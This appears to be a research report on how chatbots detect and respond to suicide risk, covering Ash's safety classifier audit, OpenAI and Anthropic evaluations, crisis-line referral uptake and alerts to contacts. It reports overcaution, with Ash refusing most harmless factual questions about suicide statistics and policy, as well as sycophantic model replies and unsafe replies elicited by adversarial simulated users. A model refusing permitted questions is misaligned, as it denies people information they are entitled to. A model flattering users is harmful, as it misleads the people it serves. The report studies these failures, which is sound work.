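In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. Only the comparisons between the randomly assigned groups avoid this problem.

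### What it would take to estimate a rate of harm

To estimate how often chatbots cause serious harm, researchers would need to know what happened to users afterwards, including suicide attempts, hospital admissions and deaths. They would also need to know how many people used the chatbot, for how long and in what state of mind. The resulting rate would mean little without a comparison group of similar people who used no chatbot, or a different version of one.

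Companies are in a good position to make that comparison because they often release a new model or safeguard to some users before others. If the order were random, researchers could match accounts to hospital and death records and see whether the early group fared better. At the US suicide rate of roughly 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a study would need to follow about 560,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% difference in suicides. A university clinic could not recruit that many people, but the two groups together would make up only about 0.12% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

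A study of people already at high risk could be much smaller. If three or four in every hundred die within two years, as Litman put it, about 2,100 people in each group would be enough to detect the same 50% difference. But researchers usually keep such people out of chatbot trials. A study that included them would need clinicians ready to step in, and that help would reduce the harm the study was meant to measure.

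Suicide attempts and hospital admissions are more common than deaths, so researchers could also start with those. They could compare the chatbot use of people admitted after an attempt with that of similar patients admitted for something else, or compare each person's use in the week before an attempt with an ordinary week. An increase before the attempt wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused it, because a person may turn to it more as they get worse, so researchers would also have to read the chatbot's replies.

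That raises a problem of privacy, which Saltz and Leibowicz list among the questions the industry has not settled. People write to chatbots partly because they expect nobody to find out. A study limited to volunteers would probably miss many of those who hide their distress, and medical records would not fill the gap. Rottenberg did not tell her therapist about her suicidal thoughts, so until her friend opened the laptop, the only record of them was in her conversations with ChatGPT.

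## How well do safety classifiers and response filters work?

A safety classifier alone can miss many people at risk, but a chatbot trained to respond to danger can catch most of the cases it misses. The best evidence comes from a company's audit of its own therapy chatbot, Ash, but the audit includes too few risky conversations to show how often both safeguards fail together. OpenAI and Anthropic report large improvements from retraining their models, although some newer models did worse than the ones they replaced.

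### What happens to one message

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that process a user's message at the same time in the therapy app Ash. For example, if a man had spent an hour asking about his debts and then typed, "The kids would be better off without me," both systems would process that message.

The conversational model writes Ash's replies. Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, trained the model on anonymised therapy records and then on examples labeled by experts. When the model detects a risk of suicide or self-injury, it is supposed to give the user a crisis line.

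Meanwhile, a separate safety classifier checks the man's message, without access to the model's reply. A fast program converts his words into numbers that represent their meaning, and flags anything that might concern suicide or self-injury. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages to filter out false alarms. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis contacts, regardless of what the model has written, and monitors the model's replies more closely for up to five turns.

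Other companies handle flagged conversations differently. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model. Gemini may redirect the user to crisis information instead of continuing the conversation, according to Saltz and Leibowicz's February 2026 survey of company policies.

Clinicians may also read a sample of conversations weeks later. If they find that neither the model nor the classifier responded to the man, it is too late to help him that evening, but the company can correct the fault.

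### When safeguards fail together

The classifier shows a banner only if both of its stages detect a risk, so it misses any risky message that either stage misses. Suppose the fast stage flags 95% of risky messages and the slower stage confirms 90% of those. Together they catch 85.5%. But requiring both stages to agree reduces false alarms. If the fast stage wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and the slower stage confirms 10% of those, only 0.5% of harmless messages trigger a banner.

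Either the conversational model or the classifier can give a user a crisis number, so the user goes without one only if both fail. If the model misses 100 of 1,000 risky conversations and the classifier misses 200, between 0 and 100 conversations will end without a referral, depending on how many both miss.

| Overlap between the misses | Conversations that both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| As much as chance would produce | 20 |
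| The classifier misses everything the model misses | 100 |

A safety classifier adds nothing if it misses every message that the conversational model misses. Some overlap is likely, because vague hints are hard for any system to interpret, but the two can also fail on different messages. One Ash user had explained a private code of shapes and colours that stood for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not react, but the conversational model recognised it and gave crisis resources.

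A filter can also remove a reply altogether, as one did with some of Claude Fable 5's in DistressBench.

### The audit of 20,000 conversations

Four of the six researchers who audited Ash work for Slingshot AI. The team drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An LLM judge checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury. If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

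In September, a flag in one of the four checks was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. This gave them more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the conversation | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also caught it | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Classifier had missed it, and psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
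| Model gave crisis resources in these confirmed cases | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| User got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Ash's conversational model made up for 96% of the classifier's confirmed misses. The three it did not make up for all involved self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, the user promised Ash that they would contact someone, but Ash gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user without giving any contacts, and the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away.

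Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800 conversations. But those 800 include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk and 456 that they did not review because the classifier had flagged them. In the other 80, the psychologists confirmed a risk that the classifier had missed, and the model failed in 3 of these, or 3.75%. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

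The classifier looks weaker by itself. The paper doesn't report its sensitivity, but we can estimate it roughly. Clinicians found a risk in six of 600 randomly sampled conversations, or 1%, which would mean about 200 in the full 20,000. The classifier missed at least 80, or 40% of that number. Because the estimate rests on only six cases, the full set could contain as many as 430 risky conversations, but even then the classifier would have missed nearly a fifth. An app that relied on it alone would leave many people without a crisis number.

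The audit doesn't show whether the classifier and the model tend to fail in the same conversations. To find out, clinicians would also have to check the model's replies in the conversations that the classifier caught. If the model failed in fewer than 3.75% of those, that would suggest the same conversations are difficult for both.

### What no failures in 600 can prove

The main audit would miss any risk that the judge, the classifier and the model all missed. To check for such cases, the clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found six risky conversations. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each.

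The judge caught all six risky conversations, but that could still be luck. A judge that caught only 54% of such conversations would catch six in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.54⁶ ≈ 0.025). The 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity is therefore 54% to 100%. The same interval applies to how often Ash gives crisis resources to someone at risk.

The sample also contained no failures in 600 conversations. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, a sample of that size would contain no failures about 5% of the time (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.5%, or 50 in every 10,000 conversations. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of cases when none of them failed (3/600 = 0.5%).

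The 0.5% rate is a share of all conversations in the sample, and 99% of those contained no risk, so Ash had no opportunity to fail in them. If 10,000 conversations included 100 risky ones, a 0.5% rate would mean 50 failures, or half of the people who needed a referral. The actual failure rate among those people is probably much lower, given the 77 out of 80 in the main audit, but the random sample can't establish that.

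To show that Ash fails fewer than 1% of people at risk, clinicians would need to review about 300 risky conversations and find no failures. If risky conversations are as common as they were in the sample, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations to find that many.

Stamatis and colleagues also give a much lower estimate of 3 to 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. They started with the three failures they had found and allowed for the judge missing up to 46% of cases. This assumes the judge is as likely to flag a failure as any other risky conversation. But a hint too vague for both the classifier and the model may also be too vague for the judge.

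The September audit found no failures among the 318 conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice, which is somewhat reassuring about borderline cases. But the audit covered only users who agreed to share their conversations, which may leave out many who hide their distress.

### A phone number may not help

The audit counts a conversation as a success if crisis resources appear, whether or not the user reads them. A cold, unhelpful reply would therefore pass if it included a hotline number, while the conversation with the person whose urge to self-harm went away counts as a failure. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn against judging safety only by whether a reply contains a hotline.

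Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. A safety plan is a document that a person and a clinician prepare together. It lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact, and steps to make the means of suicide harder to reach. Anthropic now offers Claude users a short digital safety plan alongside helplines. This could help someone who doesn't want to call, but only if they can fill it in while distressed.

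### The cost of too much caution

A chatbot can avoid giving dangerous answers by refusing to discuss suicide at all, but then it also fails to help people with harmless questions. Stamatis and colleagues took the 30 questions from the RAND study, which clinicians had rated for how risky they would be to answer, and asked Ash and six general models each question 100 times. The table shows how often three of the models answered directly.

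| Clinicians' rating of the question | Ash | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| High risk | 0% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Medium risk | 18.3% | 66.1% | 12.8% |
| Low risk | 26.6% | 92.4% | 64.6% |
| Very low risk | 5.3% | 100% | 52.5% |

Ash directly answered only about 5% of the very low-risk questions, which were about statistics and policy. GPT-5.2 answered all of them, but it also directly answered more than half of the high-risk questions. Gemini 3 Flash distinguished between the two better than either, answering about half of the very low-risk questions and directly answering none of the high-risk ones. Ash could therefore probably answer more harmless questions directly without becoming less careful about dangerous ones.

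An indirect answer can be appropriate. A therapy app may have good reason to ask why someone wants suicide statistics, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether Ash was being careful or avoiding the subject. When users asked for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 93% of the time, more than any other model. But when asked for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly only 25% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.2. Indirect answers are harder to defend in this case because the person was asking for help.

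Ash's caution did have benefits. The researchers also tested the models on ten prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. An LLM judge rated 0.4% of Ash's replies as harmful, compared with 8.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and 29% for GPT-5.2. When the tester then gave an innocent-sounding reason for asking, Ash's rate rose to 10%, about the same as Gemini's. All these tests used the models without their classifiers or other product safeguards, and newer versions have since replaced the general models.

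A user who gets a needless refusal may not try again. Someone might ask a factual question first to see whether the chatbot can discuss the subject, and conclude from a refusal that it can't. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being hospitalized against their will. A reply that suddenly switches to emergency language could make that fear worse.

People may also learn from refusals to hide warning signs. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by a writer who disguised the purpose of his questions to a chatbot while he was suicidal. Users who learn which words trigger a crisis message can avoid those words, which makes their risk harder for a classifier to detect. These studies don't measure how many people stop asking or change their wording.

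False alarms matter more if a flag blocks replies than if it only shows a banner. In the sample of 600 conversations, the judge flagged 11, five of which contained no risk. Those five took up only a little of the clinicians' time, but if a flag had ended the conversation, Ash would have turned away five people by mistake, almost as many as the six it had correctly identified.

### OpenAI's results

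OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% before the update. Clinicians also found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. However, they agreed with one another about which answers were undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the company was training its model towards a standard that experts dispute.

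OpenAI has since tested its models with simulated users who adapt to each reply and try to get the models to respond unsafely. The table shows how many of the models' replies about self-harm complied with company policy, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | 96.7% |
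| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 90.1% |

In deliberately difficult simulated conversations, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. The simulated test left out the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, and these may have caught the extra failures in the live trial. But dangerous conversations are rare, so the trial may also have included too few to reveal a change.

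A safety improvement in one model doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. An earlier update, GPT-5.1 Instant, had a similar problem when it was released in November 2025. According to OpenAI, it scored 88.3% on difficult mental health conversations, down from 94.4% for the previous model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. It also improved on conversations where no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI ran those tests with and without notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another.

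The notes could introduce errors. In OpenAI's tests, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question in a later chat as a sign of danger. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, so such mistakes probably don't affect most conversations.

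In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI's mental health and self-harm scores only measure whether the model broke the company's rules. A bland, unhelpful reply can pass such a test.

### Anthropic's results

In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai and shows a crisis banner when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. It also covers fictional stories about suicide or self-harm. The company published no error rates for the classifier, but reported how well its models replied without the classifier.

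| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several messages | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a conversation in which an older model may have replied badly | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The models had little room to improve on single messages and improved mostly in longer conversations. They refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research, so they did not improve by refusing everything.

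Anthropic had less success with sycophancy. When its models continued older conversations in which Claude may have been too agreeable, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. The company had trained Haiku to challenge users more, but reduced this tendency in Opus because it could feel excessive. Challenging users too readily can put them off, much as a needless refusal can.

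Newer Claude models have not improved on every measure. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were in some respects worse than earlier models at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Changing the system prompt on Claude.ai largely corrected this. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models, though the system prompt again helped.

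This protection may not extend to other companies' apps. A developer who builds a companion app on Claude writes their own system prompt and may leave out the instructions Anthropic relies on. Transluce found little difference between apps and the models behind them, so even the official apps may gain less than these reports suggest.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that Claude provides crisis resources when users signal suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but that it often misjudges when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to human help. The nonprofit recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support. Anthropic already requires users to be at least 18.

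### Google, Meta and the companion apps

Most large AI companies have public policies on suicide and self-harm, but Saltz and Leibowicz found that the companies are less consistent about documenting how they detect risk or judge whether their safeguards work. Google describes filters for dangerous content in Gemini. Meta offers developers Llama Guard, a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, but developers decide whether to use it and what happens when it flags content. Saltz and Leibowicz also note reports that Grok provides crisis resources inconsistently.

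The makers of Character.AI and Replika do not appear to have published comparable figures for their filters, so the best evidence comes from outside tests such as MIRROR-Eval, in which companion apps seldom referred suicidal users to human help.

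## Does crisis referral connect people with human help?

Crisis referral probably connects only a minority of people with human help. In the most relevant trial, run in 2017 on a peer-support app, 16% of users who got a list of crisis services reported trying one. Among those who answered the follow-up question, the figure was 40%. No AI company appears to have published the same figures for a chatbot.

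### From a phone number to a police visit

The lightest form of escalation is showing the user a crisis line's number, which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all do. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a stronger version that Google announced for Gemini in April 2026. When Gemini detects a possible suicidal crisis, it lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line with one touch, and this option stays available for the rest of the conversation.

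In a live transfer, or "warm handoff", the chatbot passes the user directly to a counsellor. Neither Google nor OpenAI mentions live transfers in its announcements.

OpenAI can also alert someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes alerts to parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature for adults, who can choose one person for ChatGPT to alert. In both cases, software flags a conversation, a small team of trained staff reviews it, and OpenAI sends the alert only if the staff see a serious concern.

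| Form of escalation | Who offers it | What triggers it | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line's number | Most general chatbots | The model or a safety classifier detects a risk | None |
| One-touch contact | Gemini | Signs of a possible suicidal crisis | The user chooses to make contact |
| Live transfer | Not in Google's or OpenAI's announcements | | The user would normally have to agree |
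| Review by company staff | OpenAI, before it sends an alert | An automated flag | The user has set up alerts |
| Alert to a chosen adult | ChatGPT, since May 2026 | Staff see a serious safety concern | The user and the contact both agree beforehand |
| Alert to a parent | ChatGPT, since September 2025 | Staff see signs of acute distress | The parent and teenager both agree to link accounts |
| Call to emergency services | Crisis lines; OpenAI was working on a process for teenagers in September 2025 | Imminent danger | Sometimes none |

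A trusted contact has a week to accept the invitation. If ChatGPT later flags a conversation, it first tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways for the user to get in touch themselves. OpenAI aims to finish reviewing the flagged conversation within an hour. The alert mentions only that suicide came up in a worrying way and includes none of the conversation. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, warns that the feature is not an emergency service.

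ChatGPT's crisis feature can't help anyone who hasn't set it up. Chatterjee also warned that someone in a crisis may find it difficult to set up (*NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, 2026). People who hide their distress from everyone, as Sophie Rottenberg did, seem especially unlikely to nominate a contact.

### How many people use the number

A referral helps only if the person sees it, uses it, gets an answer and benefits from the conversation. General chatbots usually show one when they recognise a crisis. Rein and colleagues found that models gave no referral in only about 2% of these cases. Much less is known about the later steps.

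*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied what people did after a referral. The trial ran on Koko, an anonymous app where users post about their troubles and other users reply. Software identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators handling the uncertain cases. Koko showed all of them a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem.

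The control group then carried on using the app. Koko asked the other group how likely they were to try the services, and 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not contacting them, each with a short reply. For example, someone who feared a police visit could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

Koko asked everyone several hours later whether they had tried any of the services.

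| | List of services only | List, question and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the trial | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Reported using a service | 130 | 159 |
| Share of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Share of all users | 16.1% | 20.5% |

If nobody who ignored the follow-up had used a service, as the bottom row assumes, Koko would have to send the extra messages to about 23 people for one more of them to seek help. This is a modest benefit, but the messages cost almost nothing.

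The most common reasons for not using the services show what a phone number leaves out:

| Reason | Share of those who were unlikely to use a service |
|---|---|
| Only wanted someone to chat with | 53.1% |
| Worried that the service would call the police | 42.5% |
| Felt that their thoughts were too intense to share | 30.7% |
| Distrusted professionals | 19.7% |
| Had no phone | 13.7% |

People who sought help reported using a crisis text line more than three times as often as a suicide hotline. Like many chatbot users, Koko's users were mostly young and already typing, so a button that starts a text conversation may help them more than one that places a call.

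One weakness of the trial is that it relied on people's own reports, some of which may be wrong. Of the users who told Koko it had misread them as being in a crisis and who later answered the follow-up, 40.7% said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some had denied a real crisis, but some may instead have answered the follow-up carelessly. Another weakness is that one of the researchers co-founded Koko.

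It's also unclear which part of the intervention worked. Reading more of the replies did not make people more likely to seek help, so asking "how likely are you to try this?" may have caused some of the effect.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar approach in the Netherlands. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's website. About 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The messages tested in the study did not get people to use a direct link to the helpline straight away, but people who saw them rated themselves more likely to make contact later.

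Far fewer people use the 988 crisis line than say they would. In a July 2026 poll by NAMI (2026), a US mental health charity, seven in ten adults said they would be likely to contact 988 in a mental health crisis. But *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use it. A 2023 survey cited in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* found that only 6% of adults in serious distress had ever used it for themselves, though the number was less than a year old at the time.

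These findings suggest that a chatbot should do more than give a hotline number. Saltz and Leibowicz describe QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), which trains ordinary people to ask someone about suicide, encourage them to accept help and direct them to it. One person they consulted asked whether chatbots could do the same. A chatbot that only displays 988 skips the persuading, which is the step Koko tried to automate.

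### Whether anyone answers

People who contact 988 usually get an answer fairly quickly, at least by phone. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a network of more than 200 local crisis centres. If nobody at a local centre answers a call within about two minutes, it goes to a national backup centre. Texts and chats go to a backup after about five minutes. The Spanish-language service has no backup, so its users may wait for any length of time.

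A state's answer rate measures how often callers reach a counsellor nearby. The rest may still reach a national backup counsellor, who can talk to a suicidal caller but knows less about local clinics and crisis teams. Alabama's answer rate rose from 68% in July 2022 to 92% in April 2026, while the average wait fell from 46 seconds to 19, according to Alabama Crisis System of Care's *988* (2026).

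GAO found that national answer rates improved for calls between July 2022 and September 2025 but fluctuated for texts and chats. The number of texts rose by about 260% over the same period, three times as fast as the number of calls. The federal agency in charge wanted local centres to answer more than 90% of texts and chats by September 2026.

Contacts to 988 in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). The federal agencies that oversee 988 lost staff in 2025, but people who represent its users told GAO auditors that the service had stayed consistent (*National Crisis and Support Hotlines*). Wisconsin's 988 service is short of money, according to Wisconsin Watch's *988 service faces a funding shortage in Wisconsin despite bipartisan support* (September 2026).

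A crisis line can also drop a specialised service while keeping the same number. 988 had a service for LGBTQ young people until the Trump administration ended it in July 2025, when its use was increasing. KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the government was restoring it in October 2026. While the service was closed, a chatbot that told a gay teenager to ask for it would have been giving outdated advice.

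If chatbots became much better at persuading people to call, crisis lines might struggle to cope. Suppose a fifth of the roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week are in the United States, and 16% of those contact 988. That would be about 43,000 people a week, compared with the average of about 113,000 contacts a week that 988 has received since its launch. Some of those people already contact 988, so the increase would be smaller but could still be large.

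Google has promised $30 million over three years to crisis lines around the world, an average of $10 million a year. By comparison, the US government's main agreement for running the 988 network has cost about $127 million a year.

### What happens during and after a call

People generally feel better by the end of a call to a crisis line. The 2026 review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers nine studies of telephone lines in countries including the United States, Britain, Taiwan and Lebanon. All nine found that suicidal distress fell after people used the line, although the studies measured it in different ways.

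Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because people tend to call when they feel worst. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) notes that a 2007 study of US crisis lines by Gould and colleagues had no control group to rule this out. In the 2007 study, only 35% of suicidal callers who received a new referral to a mental health service had made or kept an appointment two to four weeks later.

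Callers can also remain at risk of suicide long after the call. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed young people whom staff at a Chinese hotline had judged to be at high risk. Of the 1,656 callers the researchers reached again, 278 (16.8%) attempted suicide or died by suicide within a year. The true rate may be higher, because the callers they lost track of were more likely to have reported strong suicidal intent. The study doesn't show that the hotline failed, since nobody knows how many callers would have attempted suicide or died by suicide without it.

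The most hopeful evidence comes from death records. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) describes a study that compared suicides after the launch of 988 with the number expected from earlier trends. Among people aged 15 to 34, there were about 4,400 fewer suicides than expected, a difference of 11%. In the states that used 988 most, the difference was 18%.

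Suicides fell more in states where people use the 988 crisis line more, as one would expect if the line saves lives. But those states may also have improved other mental health services at the same time. PolicyLab, a research centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, goes too far in treating the question of whether 988 works as settled, since its own post acknowledges that the data can't show causation.

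Combining the figures gives a rough estimate of what happens to 1,000 people after an app shows them a list of services. This assumes that nine in ten people who try a service reach a counsellor, and that the counsellor refers all of them for further care.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| See the list | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Try a service | 160 | 400 |
| Reach a counsellor | 144 | 360 |
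| Make or keep an appointment | 50 | 126 |

These numbers come from different people, services and years, so only the general pattern is reliable. By far the largest drop-off happens before anyone picks up the phone. The bottom row doesn't count everyone the referral helped, because one good conversation may get a person through the night without an appointment.

### Referrals that put people off

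A chatbot can give a crisis line number that doesn't work where the user lives, such as 988 for someone in Britain. OpenAI says that ChatGPT shows local helplines, but a companion app that relies on the model's training data for the number could easily get it wrong. A milder problem in the United States is that 988 still routes texts by the sender's area code, so a student who has moved across the country may reach a counsellor near her old home. The government plans to fix this by April 2027.

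People may also stop noticing a referral that is repeated too often. A widow who gets the same paragraph about 988 every time she mentions her husband will probably stop reading it, and may then overlook it when she needs it. These studies did not test whether this happens. Gemini's permanent button avoids repeating the message, though people may learn to ignore the button too.

A chatbot can also use a referral to end a difficult conversation. More than half of the reluctant Koko users just wanted to chat, so if a chatbot gives someone like them a phone number and stops talking, they lose the only help they were willing to accept. It would be safer for the chatbot to continue the conversation, ask what is stopping them from making contact and offer to help them write the first text.

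The user still has to make contact alone. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess suicide risk. A live transfer would come closest to providing this and would suit people who prefer typing, but the crisis line would need enough counsellors to accept transfers.

Some people have already tried a crisis line and regretted it. In *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, centre staff said that callers' past experiences with crisis services affect how well safety planning works. They also described regular callers who find neither the line nor local services helpful. Such callers have good reason to doubt that 988 will help when a chatbot keeps recommending it. The chatbot could ask what went wrong and suggest someone else, such as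 a friend or a doctor they trust.

### The case for alerts, and the case against

The case for alerts is strongest when somebody nearby would help if they knew the user was at risk. If OpenAI's systems flagged Adam Raine's messages, as his parents allege, an alert could have warned them months before he died. OpenAI introduced its parental alerts a month after they sued. It accepts that some will be false alarms, but argues that alerting a parent needlessly is better than staying silent.

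Koko's figures give some idea of how many false alarms automatic alerts might cause. Of the 1,580 users it identified, 281 said it had misread them and 264 said they had been writing about somebody else. An app that automatically alerted a relative would have sent 545 alerts, more than a third of the total, about people who said they were not in a crisis. Some were probably hiding one, but the others would have had to explain a frightening message to their family.

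Staff review should prevent many of these mistakes, but it is hard to provide for everyone. If 1% of ChatGPT's users chose a trusted contact, and they showed signs of suicidal planning as often as other users, staff would have about 80 conversations an hour to review. At five minutes each, that would require seven reviewers at any given moment. If OpenAI extended the feature to all its users, it would need about 670, working in dozens of languages.

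A correct alert can still do harm if it goes to the wrong person. About 3% of the Koko users who confirmed being in a crisis reported abuse as their main concern. If a teenager's parent is the abuser, an alert to that parent could make home more dangerous. Adults can avoid this by choosing their own contact, but a teenager may have little choice about linking accounts. Teenagers can turn off the parental controls, as Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent.

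Alerts may also make people less honest with the chatbot. A man who knows that writing about suicide could trigger an alert to his wife may avoid the subject, and then the chatbot will neither detect the danger nor alert her. OpenAI reduces this risk for adults by making the feature optional, sharing no transcripts and warning the user first. It has not published how many alerts it has sent, how many were mistaken or whether people confide less after signing up, so nobody else can tell whether the feature does more good than harm.

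Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicidal crises, and from others in the field, that emergency intervention can be especially dangerous for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. They add that some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. But when someone is about to die and nobody else can reach them, sending an ambulance or the police may be the only way left to save them.

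If AI companies start calling the police themselves, they could weaken one of the few ways to encourage people to seek help. Koko could reassure its users that a call to a crisis line very rarely leads to a police visit. A chatbot could give the same reassurance about 988, but a user may not believe it if the company behind the chatbot can also send the police.

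## What do clinical guidelines ask of AI screening and crisis care?

US guidance favours screening adults for depression, as long as someone then diagnoses and treats the people it identifies. British and Canadian bodies are more sceptical. Under the guideline for England, staff should not use scores to predict who will die by suicide or to decide who gets treatment. These documents were written for questionnaires and clinics, but most of their reasoning applies to AI too. Guidance on AI itself is newer and leaves more questions open.

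### Screening for depression

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel of experts, recommends screening all adults for depression. Its *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) gives the recommendation a B grade, based on moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. *American Family Physician* reprinted it with the same grade in March 2026 as *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults*. *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* recommends screening from ages 12 to 18 and finds too little evidence on screening younger children.

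Screening in this sense is for people with no recognised signs of depression. Someone who tells a chatbot they feel hopeless has already shown a sign, so they need an assessment whatever their screening score.

The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend a screening programme for depression in adults. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for England's health service, instead asks clinicians to watch for depression and ask people who may have it two short questions about mood and interest. In 2013, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care recommended against routine screening of adults, but called this a weak recommendation based on very poor evidence. In 2022, it also advised against giving a questionnaire with a cutoff score to everyone who is pregnant or has recently given birth, though it still expected clinicians to ask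 these patients how they were feeling.

Much of the disagreement is about what the trials tested. The USPSTF drew on 17 trials with 18,437 participants, 93% of them women. In the eight trials that measured depression about six months later, screening programmes lowered the odds of it by 40%. If 20% of the comparison group were depressed at that point, about 13% of the programme group would be. But most of the programmes also included help with managing patients' care, and only four of the 17 trials had an unscreened comparison group. In the others, everyone was screened, but only one group's clinicians saw the results. The trials are therefore good evidence for combining screening with better care, but much weaker evidence for using a screening score alone.

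According to the USPSTF, the benefit of screening depends on follow-up, because anyone who screens positive needs further evaluation and, if appropriate, treatment. If a test as accurate as the PHQ-9 flagged 220 people, 85 of them depressed, and the local clinic could assess only 50, it would find about 19 of the 85. A better test that caught 95 depressed people with no extra false alarms would raise that to 21. Hiring a second clinician and assessing 100 people with the original test would raise it to 39.

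### Screening for suicide risk

The US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults for suicide risk. It found only one trial of such screening, which followed 443 patients for two weeks. The US Department of Veterans Affairs still recommends screening all veterans.

Another trial in the same review involved 18,882 adults whose answers to the ninth PHQ-9 question suggested a raised risk of suicide. Care management made no clear difference, but adults who received low-intensity online training in coping skills had a rate of suicide attempts 29% higher than those who received usual care. The plausible range was 2% to 64%, so the true effect could be very small, and the trial tested a skills course, not a chatbot. Still, a developer who plans to send flagged users to a light online programme can't assume that it is harmless.

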